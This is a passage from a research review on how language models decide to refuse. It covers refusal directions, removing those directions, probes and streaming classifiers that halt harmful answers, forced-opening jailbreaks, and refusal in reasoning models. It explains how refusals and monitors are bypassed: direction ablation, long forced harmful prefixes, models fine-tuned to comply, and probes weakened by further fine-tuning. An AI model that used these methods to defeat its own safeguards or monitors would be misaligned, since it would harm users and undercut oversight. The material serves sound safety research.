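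The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, one from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and several from harmful requests produced moral objections. This matches the variety in wording that Li and colleagues counted and suggests that a model's style of refusing can vary while its tendency to refuse stays the same.

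Removing the directions gave a less uniform result. Removing a direction calculated from one kind of refusal turned 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, depending on the direction. Removing one calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% of them into answers. In Llama-3 8B, the figures were 14% to 39% for the single directions and 70% for the mixed one. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core, which the mixed direction captures best. The individual percentages need some caution, because removing the direction for general safety refusals changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while Joad and colleagues write that it makes safety refusals collapse.

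To look for this core, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, many of which people can interpret. At the token just before the answer, a small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal. A larger set, including features for legal disclaimers, was active in only one or a few kinds. Different directions would then be different mixtures that share some features, which explains how they can have similar effects.

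### What feeds the direction

Features of this kind also help show what happens at earlier layers. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma-2-2B, measured how strongly the refusal direction was present in layer 15 at the last token of the prompt. It then calculated the gradient of that measurement with respect to the hidden states in layer 5 to find which change in those states would increase the measurement most.

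The features that matched the gradient were mostly about possible harms in the request. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", they included sexual content and sexual violence. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, they included scams and fakes. Gemma normally answered both requests. When the researchers strengthened the scam feature, Gemma responded to the payment question by refusing to explain how to scam people. When they strengthened the sexual content feature, it responded to the hugging request by refusing to write sexually explicit material.

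These refusals were more specific than those produced by adding the refusal direction itself. With only the direction added, Gemma refused to answer the payment question, then wrote that asking to be paid for a service is legitimate. Features in earlier layers apparently affect what the model takes the request to be about, whereas the refusal direction makes it refuse without a specific objection.

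The study suggests that early and middle layers identify what is wrong with the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into words. The evidence for the first step comes from three hand-written requests that the model was already close to refusing, and the researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

The researchers intervened only on the tokens of the prompt and stopped once Gemma began to answer, but it still refused. A change made before the first token of the answer can therefore be enough to produce a refusal. The change could also have acted later, because every token of the answer draws on the hidden states of the prompt.

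### Depth and backups

In a model's last layers, a direction that predicts refusal may represent little more than the next word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3-1.7B for replies where the model says it doesn't know something, not for safety refusals. The ten tokens that this direction promoted most were all versions of "as", the most common first word of those replies. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers because of the same concern.

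Late layers can also override a signal from earlier ones, so a refusal signal in the middle of the network is only one contribution to the outcome. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) pushed models towards a compliant persona, and they stopped refusing. Adding the refusal direction back at a late layer restored the refusals, but adding it at an earlier layer didn't. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traced most of the push towards a refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B to a late layer and found an equally strong push against it from another.

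Refusal also doesn't depend on any one contribution, because a later layer can restore a signal that researchers removed at an earlier one. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes finding such backups by setting chosen features to zero and checking whether the model still refuses. Joad and colleagues cite a finding of "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier features. Removing a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, disables backups that use that direction but not those that use another.

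Backups may be one reason why removal doesn't always work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the procedure and reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 68% to 20%. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an independent researcher removed one direction from Llama-3.2-3B and could get it to comply only about 15% of the time. The same researcher's notes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, *llama 1b*, show that the direction changes gradually with depth and is similar only in nearby layers. A direction taken from one layer would then miss much of the signal in the others.

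*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also complicates the account of Zhao and colleagues. At layer 11, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among the requests it answered, although that account implies they should resemble other refused requests. The mistaken refusals may depend on something that this layer or this direction doesn't capture.

### Following the direction through an answer

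All of these readings come from prompt tokens. To see whether a refusal is a single event or something the model keeps up, researchers would need to measure the refusal direction at each token of ordinary answers. No one seems to have published such measurements for models without a chain of thought.

Chua and colleagues come closest to tracking harmfulness and refusal signals through an answer. They calculated new directions for both from the answers themselves, but they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens. An average can't distinguish a signal that lasts for all 32 tokens from one that is strong for five and then vanishes. The signals evidently do change during an answer, because they peaked at different tokens under different attacks, so the attacks were compared by measuring each one at its peak.

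Even a full curve of the direction's strength at each token would be hard to interpret. If the direction were strong through the opening "I can't help with that" and weak afterwards, the model might have stopped representing the refusal, or the refusal already in the text might be enough to keep it refusing. A strong signal at token 50 would also be ambiguous, since it could come from the model reading "can't" earlier in the text. Researchers would have to resample the answer from the same positions to learn whether the signal still affected the outcome.

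Kompella and Mahajan tested whether an influence has to continue to produce a refusal, though they used a reasoning model, Sarvam-30B, whose generated text includes its chain of thought. Adding a harmfulness direction in a middle layer during a single pass raised the score of a refusal token for about two layers, but the effect disappeared by the output. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. In this model, at least, the refusal built up over many tokens.

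### Is there a decision before the first token?

In chat models without a chain of thought, the hidden states at the end of the prompt usually encode a strong tendency to refuse or to answer. Howard and colleagues predicted refusals under greedy decoding almost perfectly from these states, and *EmoRSS* (2026) also uses a probe at the last prompt token to separate refusals from compliance.

Part of this is unavoidable at the position that produces the first token. The more informative findings are that the signal appears in the middle layers, well before the model has to produce a word, and that very different requests share much of it. The experiment on Gemma's upstream features also shows that changing the prompt's hidden states can change the outcome. It is therefore reasonable to say that, in ordinary use, a model given a clearly harmful request has almost entirely decided whether to refuse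 before it writes anything.

But putting the first words of a harmful answer after the prompt can override the tendency. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the added words leave every hidden state in the prompt unchanged, including any refusal signal in the header. Later tokens can still draw on that signal, yet five tokens of a harmful answer were enough to get many harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

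The most likely explanation is that the signal mostly affects the opening of the answer. It makes "I can't" very probable, and the model then continues in line with those words. Researchers could test this by removing the refusal direction only from the prompt in one experiment, and only from the answer after a forced refusal opening in another. If the explanation is right, the first change should prevent most refusals and the second should prevent few.

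## Does a model still recognise harm once it has begun to answer?

When someone forces an answer to begin with 500 tokens of dangerous instructions, most models continue it, even though any reader could see the harm. Either their hidden states contain no information that the answer is harmful, or they contain it but it no longer leads to a refusal. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that the hidden states do contain this information, and that developers can use it to stop an answer at any point.

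### Refusals after long forced openings

Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues had to produce some. They fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's training service until it complied with every request in four sets of harmful requests, including HEx-PHI and the widely used AdvBench. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then used up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers as forced openings for other models.

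The plotted models refused nearly all of the AdvBench requests when no opening was forced, but fewer than 10% after 25 forced tokens. They included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, so the weakness wasn't limited to older models such as Llama-2. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was still below 25% after 100 tokens.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' results for Llama-2, because Zhang and colleagues counted explicit refusals and not harmful answers.

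### Reading hidden states during an answer

To find out what the models' hidden states contained at this stage, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. They used about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers, each cut to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they recorded the hidden state at the latest token. They also temporarily inserted an assistant header, as if the model were about to begin a new reply, and recorded the hidden state at one of the header's tokens.

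Probes on the inserted header classified more than 99.5% of new examples correctly, in models from several developers. Probes on the last written token did much worse at every layer. Two thirds of the examples were harmless, so always guessing "harmless" would score 67%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header's hidden states for harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the start of the answer and separated as it got longer, while those at the last written token became more mixed.

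Inserting the word "assistant" worked well even without the rest of the header, while inserting a line break worked much less well. This is probably because the header prepares the model to start a reply, including any refusal, just as it does at the end of the prompt. Halfway through a sentence, the hidden state is mostly used to predict the next word.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked seven features linked to refusal through one harmful answer in Gemma-2. The features were almost inactive throughout the answer and became active on the inserted header. This fits the explanation, but it is a single example, and the networks used to identify the features were trained on the base version of Gemma.

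Ordinary answer tokens contain more of this information than the comparison suggests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that reads every layer and averages its output over 16 tokens. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse with fewer layers or without the averaging. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) also reports that probes on reasoning models give stable readings when they combine many tokens, but not when they use only the last one. A probe on a single token at a single layer therefore gives a noisy reading, which may account for much of the header's advantage.

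### Two ways to stop the answer

Zhang and colleagues turned the inserted header into two checks that run while the model writes. The fresh-reply check works as follows:

1. After every 100 tokens, software makes a copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer.
2. It adds an assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens of a new reply.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the original answer ends. If they don't, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

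This needs no training and no access to hidden states, but the model may write up to 20 extra tokens for every 100 that the user sees.

The header probe also adds a header, but the model writes nothing after it. The software runs the header through the model once and gives the probe the hidden state of one header token at a chosen layer. If the probe classifies the answer as harmful, the software stops the answer.

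Anthropic doesn't give outside researchers access to Claude's hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues could run only the fresh-reply check on Claude Sonnet 4. They also couldn't insert formatting tokens directly, so they sent an extra assistant message containing just the word "assistant" and assumed that Anthropic's software would add a header to it. The refusal rate rose to at least 90%, even after openings of 2,500 tokens.

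The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The refusal columns show results after a 500-token harmful opening. The last two columns show how often each check wrongly stopped answers to harmless questions. These questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Check | Refused, AdvBench | Refused, HEx-PHI | False refusals, MMLU | False refusals, XSTest |
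|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Fresh reply | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 100% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |

The 14% in the top row is Gemma's own refusals, and the rows below it show only the checks' mistakes. A user would face both, so a probe with a 0.4% error rate doesn't make Gemma less likely to refuse a harmless question at the start.

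A version of Gemma with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the requests, depending on the test set. The header probe stayed close to 100% on all nine models in the main comparison, even with the longest openings.

The header probe also adds little computation, because it reuses results that the software stored while the model was writing. Each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer was. A separate guard model needed almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer. But that guard reread the whole answer at each check. Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this computation by having their classifier process the answer in batches and store its earlier results.

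### Is the probe reading the model or the text?

The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model has assessed its own answer. By the 500th token of a harmful answer, the text contains many alarming words, and a probe could learn to detect those.

The guard models in the table are a useful comparison because they see only the text of the request and the answer. IBM's Granite Guardian did almost as well as the header probe after forced openings. It did even better in most of the jailbreak tests, where the models wrote the whole answer themselves. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded, averaged over four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests.

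| Model | No check | Fresh reply | Header probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Granite Guardian's lead may be partly due to a stricter threshold, since it also raised more false alarms on XSTest. Even so, a separate model could identify nearly all of these answers as harmful from the text alone. We would therefore expect the header probe to score highly whether or not the writing model's safety training contributed to that score.

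These figures also don't measure how much of the answer the user had read before it was stopped. Zhang and colleagues ran a check every 25 tokens and counted an attack as blocked if any check stopped the answer, even a late one.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for doubt, based on probes that classify requests. The probes were at least 98% accurate on requests from the collections used in training, but often failed on requests from new collections. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on one set of harmful requests. On the familiar collections, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes.

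Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, they recognised 83% to 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are phrased. They did about as well on base models as on safety-trained ones, so their success didn't depend on safety training. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the safety-trained models were right at least 96% of the time, so they could recognise harm even though the probes weren't detecting that ability.

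The same could be true of the header probe. Its harmful training examples came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply, and the same kind of model wrote the forced openings in the tests. The harmless examples came from other sources, so a probe could do well on this data by recognising the fine-tuned model's style.

The jailbreak results count against this explanation, because Gemma wrote all the answers itself, and the probe stopped nearly all the harmful ones while rarely stopping answers to harmless questions. So the probe was detecting more than the author's style, though perhaps only the harmful content of the text.

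Two further results suggest that probes use information other than the plain text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They also found that averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's blocked more attacks than either did alone. The hidden states may contain information that the classifiers miss, but a simple probe would also make different mistakes from a large model for other reasons.

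For the second result, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on harmless instructions and kept using the old probe. After 1,000 training steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of answers with 100-token harmful openings, but AutoDAN jailbreaks got past it 44% of the time, up from 2%. If the new answers were as plainly harmful as the old ones, the probe must depend on hidden states that the training changed, because a classifier that read only the text should still have caught them. The answers may also have become less harmful. The attack success rate would not reflect this, because it counted any answer that no check stopped.

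A better way to rule out the influence of harmful text in the answer is to measure the model's hidden states before any such text exists. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only the hidden states after the first token of an answer to estimate whether the finished answer will be harmful. If the predictor succeeds, it can't be relying on harmful words in the answer, though it could still be relying on the wording of the request.

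### What a fresh refusal adds

A fresh refusal is a different kind of evidence, because the model writes it. It shows that the model still tends to refuse when it starts a new reply, but not that it has recognised the answer as harmful. The request is still in the text, and these models refuse undisguised harmful requests almost every time they start a reply. After a forced opening, the fresh reply may just be the refusal the model would have given at the beginning.

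Jailbreaks are a better test because the model has already begun to answer the disguised request instead of refusing it. On Gemma, the fresh-reply check cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 76.5% to 19.5%, probably because what the request disguised can be explicit in the unfinished answer.

Repetition could also explain part of the drop. With a check every 25 tokens, a 500-token answer gives the model 20 chances to refuse. If each fresh reply to a disguised request has an independent 10% chance of being a refusal, at least one of the 20 will be a refusal 88% of the time, even if the text already written has no effect on that chance. Researchers could measure the effect of repetition by asking for 20 fresh replies to the request alone.

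The fresh-reply check was also weaker on models that were easier to attack. On Ministral 8B, it reduced the attack success rate only from 98% to 60%, while the header probe reduced it to 2%. Ministral's hidden states differed between harmful and harmless answers, but the model often failed to refuse when it started a fresh reply. Work on separate harmfulness and refusal directions has found that the same gap between representing harm and refusing can appear at the end of the prompt.

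The fresh-reply check gives the model a new opening every 100 tokens, and the opening is where its safety training has the most effect. This works around shallow alignment, but Gemma's recoverability is as low as before, because without the inserted header it would still continue the harmful text. The check would be much less useful for a model whose openings were unreliable.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the model's reaction without starting a new reply. Its method, SafeProbing, is based on the observation that models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer. At a random fifth of the tokens, it adds the words "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures the probability the model gives to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. If the average loss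 on those words is below 2.0 (a typical probability above about 14% per token), the answer stops and the user gets a fixed refusal.

On average across seven kinds of attack, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 31% of attempts without SafeProbing and 95% with it. Some of the improvement comes from extra training, because a fine-tuned copy of the model checks the response while the original writes it. But the original model also tended to assign the disclaimer a higher probability after harmful text than after harmless text.

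SafeProbing worked best right after the harmful text appeared and became much weaker later, while the header probe became more accurate as the answer grew. The wording of the disclaimer may explain the difference. Its "this" most naturally refers to whatever came just before it, which may be a harmless closing remark, whereas a new reply has to respond to the whole conversation.

### Checks on answers in live services

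A check at the end of the prompt can miss disguised requests, which is one reason to check during the answer. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read the prompt's final token. The probes caught at least 96% of plainly worded harmful requests from two standard test sets, but missed a substantial share of harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. Making them more sensitive would have caused more false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The answer can provide more evidence of harm, because an answer that is useful to the attacker usually has to contain some of the harmful content.

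Developers already use checks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a two-stage system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The system covers weapons of mass destruction, so these results may not carry over to other kinds of harm.

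Such a probe can overestimate the harm in an answer's harmless opening if every training token carries the label of the whole exchange. For example, if two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, the probe learns to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then score the shared paragraph as harmless and respond only when the harmful part begins.

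Other monitors predict where an answer is heading. StreamGuard, presented in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates from the text alone how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are. On a test with streamed answers, it intervened on time more often than a comparable monitor that waited for a violation. *AERIC* (2026) also aims to give early warning, but it uses the hidden states that the model already computes as it answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) combines judging the text so far with predicting where it is heading. It trains a separate monitor on 29,000 exchanges with a label for every token, and uses the label of the whole response to guide the monitor's judgement of unfinished text.

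A monitor that predicts whether an answer will be harmful comes closer to showing where the model decides than one that detects harmful text. If its predictions are accurate by the tenth token, the outcome is at least predictable by then. But a good monitor could predict this from patterns in similar answers, even if the model could still switch to refusing.

### Whose refusal is it?

Anthropic's documentation distinguishes a stop by a classifier from a refusal by a model. *Handle streaming refusals* has one entry for refusals by streaming classifiers and another for ordinary text responses "when the model itself refuses". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) make the same distinction in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

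The distinction matters once a classifier has stopped an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, classifiers on recent Claude models can stop a response before it begins or partway through, and a developer can arrange for another Claude model to take over. If the response is streaming, the second model continues from the text written so far. Claude Opus 4.8 normally rejects forced openings, but Bricken and colleagues describe an exception for this case. The first model may not have been about to refuse, and the second may finish the answer, so the user could receive a complete answer even though a classifier stopped it partway.

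Under the definition of recoverability, a stop by an outside classifier doesn't count as the model's decision, because it doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities. The header probe is less clear because it reads the model's hidden states, but people chose the examples, the threshold and what happens when the probe detects harm. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off the fine-tuned weights while processing the inserted header barely affected how well the probe detected harmful openings. The fresh-reply check comes closest to being the model's own refusal, because the model writes the words, although software controls when it is asked to.

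On a hosted service, it may matter little which component stops a dangerous answer, as long as the answer stops early enough. It matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own machine can leave out the probe, the guard and the inserted header, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The model will then continue the harmful answer as before.

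## Where do reasoning models decide?

A model that reasons before it answers could decide to refuse at the end of the prompt, during its reasoning, or only when the answer starts. In a 2025 study, revised in May 2026, Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where this decision happens in four open models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made two of the four models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. It trained small Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 outputs from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The third model, Qwen3-8B, also learned to reason by distillation. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to reason about safety rules.

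### Does the reasoning change the outcome?

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five test sets. For this first experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, so most prompts had 25 answers. A judge model scored each answer without seeing the reasoning. A refusal scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they were.

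If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same chain would vary as much as answers that followed different chains. The team measured variation by the standard deviation. In their example, a prompt has two chains, and every answer scores 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 over all the answers, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation.

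| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers after one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models, but some of that reduction comes from using small groups. Suppose five chains each produce five answers, and one of the 25 answers scores 1 by chance while the rest score 0. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain with the odd answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. That average is less than half of 0.196 even though the reasoning had no effect, so the halving in the DeepSeek models is weaker evidence than it looks.

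Chance can't explain the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B, or the results on some individual prompts. On a prompt about how to commit identity theft, the five chains from DeepSeek's Llama-8B led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any chain. For prompts like this, the reasoning clearly affects whether the model refuses.

Low variation between chains is harder to interpret, because a model might decide before it starts reasoning, or it might decide during the reasoning and reach the same result every time.

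### One sentence can be enough

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the rest of the chain of thought after each sentence to find where the outcome settled. They tested two models on 32 prompts each. They picked prompts whose outcome varied a lot between chains but hardly at all within one, so the results describe the cases where reasoning matters most. Models may refuse a typical harmful request whatever the chain contains.

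In DeepSeek's Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the reasoning and often almost disappeared after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually.

The team then took first sentences from the Llama model's own reasoning chains, forced the model to begin its reasoning with each one, and sampled 15 completions per sentence. The table shows some of the results for the identity theft prompt. The last column is for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B when it had to start with the same sentence.

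| Part of the first sentence | Llama-8B score | Qwen-7B score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The first two sentences have almost the same content, but one led to compliance nearly every time and the other never did. The paper prints 28 such sentences for six prompts. Twelve mention a user, someone asking, or a query to respond to, and none of these scored above 0.11 with the Llama model. The other 16 treat the task as the model's own, and they scored between 0.18 and 0.99. A model may tend to judge a request after describing it as someone else's, and to keep working on a problem once it has started. But the sentences were not written to test this idea, and they differ in other ways too.

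The model wrote these first sentences itself, whereas the experiments on chat models forced the opening. It can produce either kind of sentence from the same prompt, and whether it refuses depends largely on which one it happens to sample. This looks like shallow alignment at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer.

The similar scores from Qwen-7B may mean that both models picked up the pattern from R1, their shared teacher, but Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test R1 itself. They suggest that distillation can teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation without actually deliberating, which would explain why GPT-OSS-20B settles more slowly.

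There are other possible explanations. GPT-OSS-20B is larger and was given different prompts, since each model was tested on prompts where its own responses varied. The examples listed for DeepSeek's Llama include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post against surrogacy, which is much closer to the borderline and may take longer to judge. The plots also measure position as a share of the chain. The GPT-OSS-20B refusals printed in the paper have only a few sentences of reasoning, so one sentence can take up a fifth of the chain.

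### What a probe can read before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied a much wider set of prompts, with 2,500 harmful ones, most of them jailbreaks, and up to 6,750 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. The models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning.

A probe trained on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning ranked a case that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The first word itself barely helped predict the outcome. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, much as it does in chat models.

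The probe was still far from perfect, correctly predicting refusal or compliance 76% to 88% of the time, with the two outcomes weighted equally. Howard and colleagues' probe on chat models was almost perfect at ranking refusals against compliances, although they used greedy decoding and different prompts.

Ri and colleagues next cut reasoning chains after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it kept falling at later cuts.

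They conclude that later reasoning mostly follows a direction set early on. But an average of 0.2 could mean that every cut leaves about a 5% chance of the less common outcome, or that roughly a fifth of the cuts leave both outcomes equally likely. The measure also compares the eight answers only with each other. If the models answered directly from the shortened reasoning, as the description suggests, the full reasoning might still have led to a different outcome.

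Turning the reasoning off is a more direct test. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, so reasoning changed it for as many as 30%. Reasoning didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three of the models complied more often with both kinds when they reasoned, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

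Some chains of thought contain an apparent turn, where a sentence that leans towards refusing is followed by one that leans towards helping. Ri and colleagues found at least one such turn in 15% to 34% of chains. They sampled 100 answers from before each turn and 100 from after it. Between 71% and 92% of the turns, depending on the model, had no detectable effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

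The turns that had an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction their wording suggested. So the reasoning text can change the decision, but it rarely does.

These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who saw GPT-OSS-20B settle more slowly. Ri and colleagues averaged over many prompts on which the model is fairly consistent, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for prompts on which it is inconsistent.

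### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, described what looks like a very late decision. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each of 256 examples. The refusals were replies to harmful requests from AdvBench, and the other replies came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its estimate of the chance of refusal the refusal score.

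In reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests, including the two distilled DeepSeek models, the score rose and then stayed high through much of the reasoning, about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the formatting tokens that close the reasoning just before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refused harmful requests more reliably, showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

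Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse, which the model suppresses at the last moment. But the probe could have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead, because all the refusals in its training data were about harmful subjects and all the other examples were about ordinary ones. The score would then stay high while the model writes about a bomb, whether or not it is going to help. At the closing tokens, where the hidden state is used to predict the first word of the answer, the score would depend more on whether a refusal is coming.

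Ri and colleagues' measurements fit this second interpretation. They compared the hidden states of reasoning chains that ended in refusal with those of chains that ended in compliance. The two groups were well separated at the first token of the reasoning, much less so in the middle, and well separated again at the end. A strong signal about the outcome in the middle should have kept the groups apart there. But the measure of separation also falls when chains differ more in subject matter, so a weaker signal could have been present throughout.

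To find out what causes the cliff, Yin and colleagues scored each attention head by how much it raised or lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered the score most brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%, so these heads evidently help the model to comply. But the paper's formula scales down a head's output at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads have this effect at the closing tokens.

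Another of their experiments suggests that something in the longer reasoning before the cliff made compliance more likely. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often.

They also used the cliff to choose training data, picking the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest drops in score. Training on these reduced the success rate of attacks on the two DeepSeek models from about 32% to between 3% and 5%. Training on the full set reduced it to between 1% and 2.5%. They don't report a test with 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

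DeepSeek's Llama-8B shows both the cliff and the early commitment, and the two can occur in the same chain. When the model begins with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", resampling shows that it will almost certainly comply. The probe's score may still stay high for hundreds of tokens, because the text is about a crime, and drop only when the answer is about to start. The cliff would then be the point where this probe detects the early commitment. Researchers could check this by measuring the cliff separately for chains that begin with each of the two identity theft sentences.

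### Removing the refusal direction

In chat models, removing a single direction from the hidden states suppresses most refusals and does little harm to other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the same on their four reasoning models. They took one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens, and tested both on 24 prompts that all four models had refused.

The average score after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction, so the method is less reliable on these models than on chat models. Their scores on harmless tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning also typically fell by 5% to 30% of the original value. These models seem to use some of what the removed direction represents for ordinary reasoning.

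Part of the shortfall comes from unfinished reasoning chains rather than refusals. When the team removed the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, 40% of its chains never finished, and the team scored these as 0. Nearly all the chains that did finish led to compliance. On a broader set of 487 prompts, removing either direction reduced GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93% to 7% or less.

As in the chat model experiments, the team removed the direction at every token, so the results can't show at which tokens it matters. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of the hidden states and the written reasoning in DeepSeek's Llama-8B. Pushing the hidden states away from refusal overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, but nearly all when the model could rewrite its reasoning under the same push. The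 rewritten reasoning still overturned about half after the push was switched off. In this model, both the written reasoning and the hidden states sustain a refusal, and changing only one often isn't enough to overturn it.

### Mentioning a concern without acting on it

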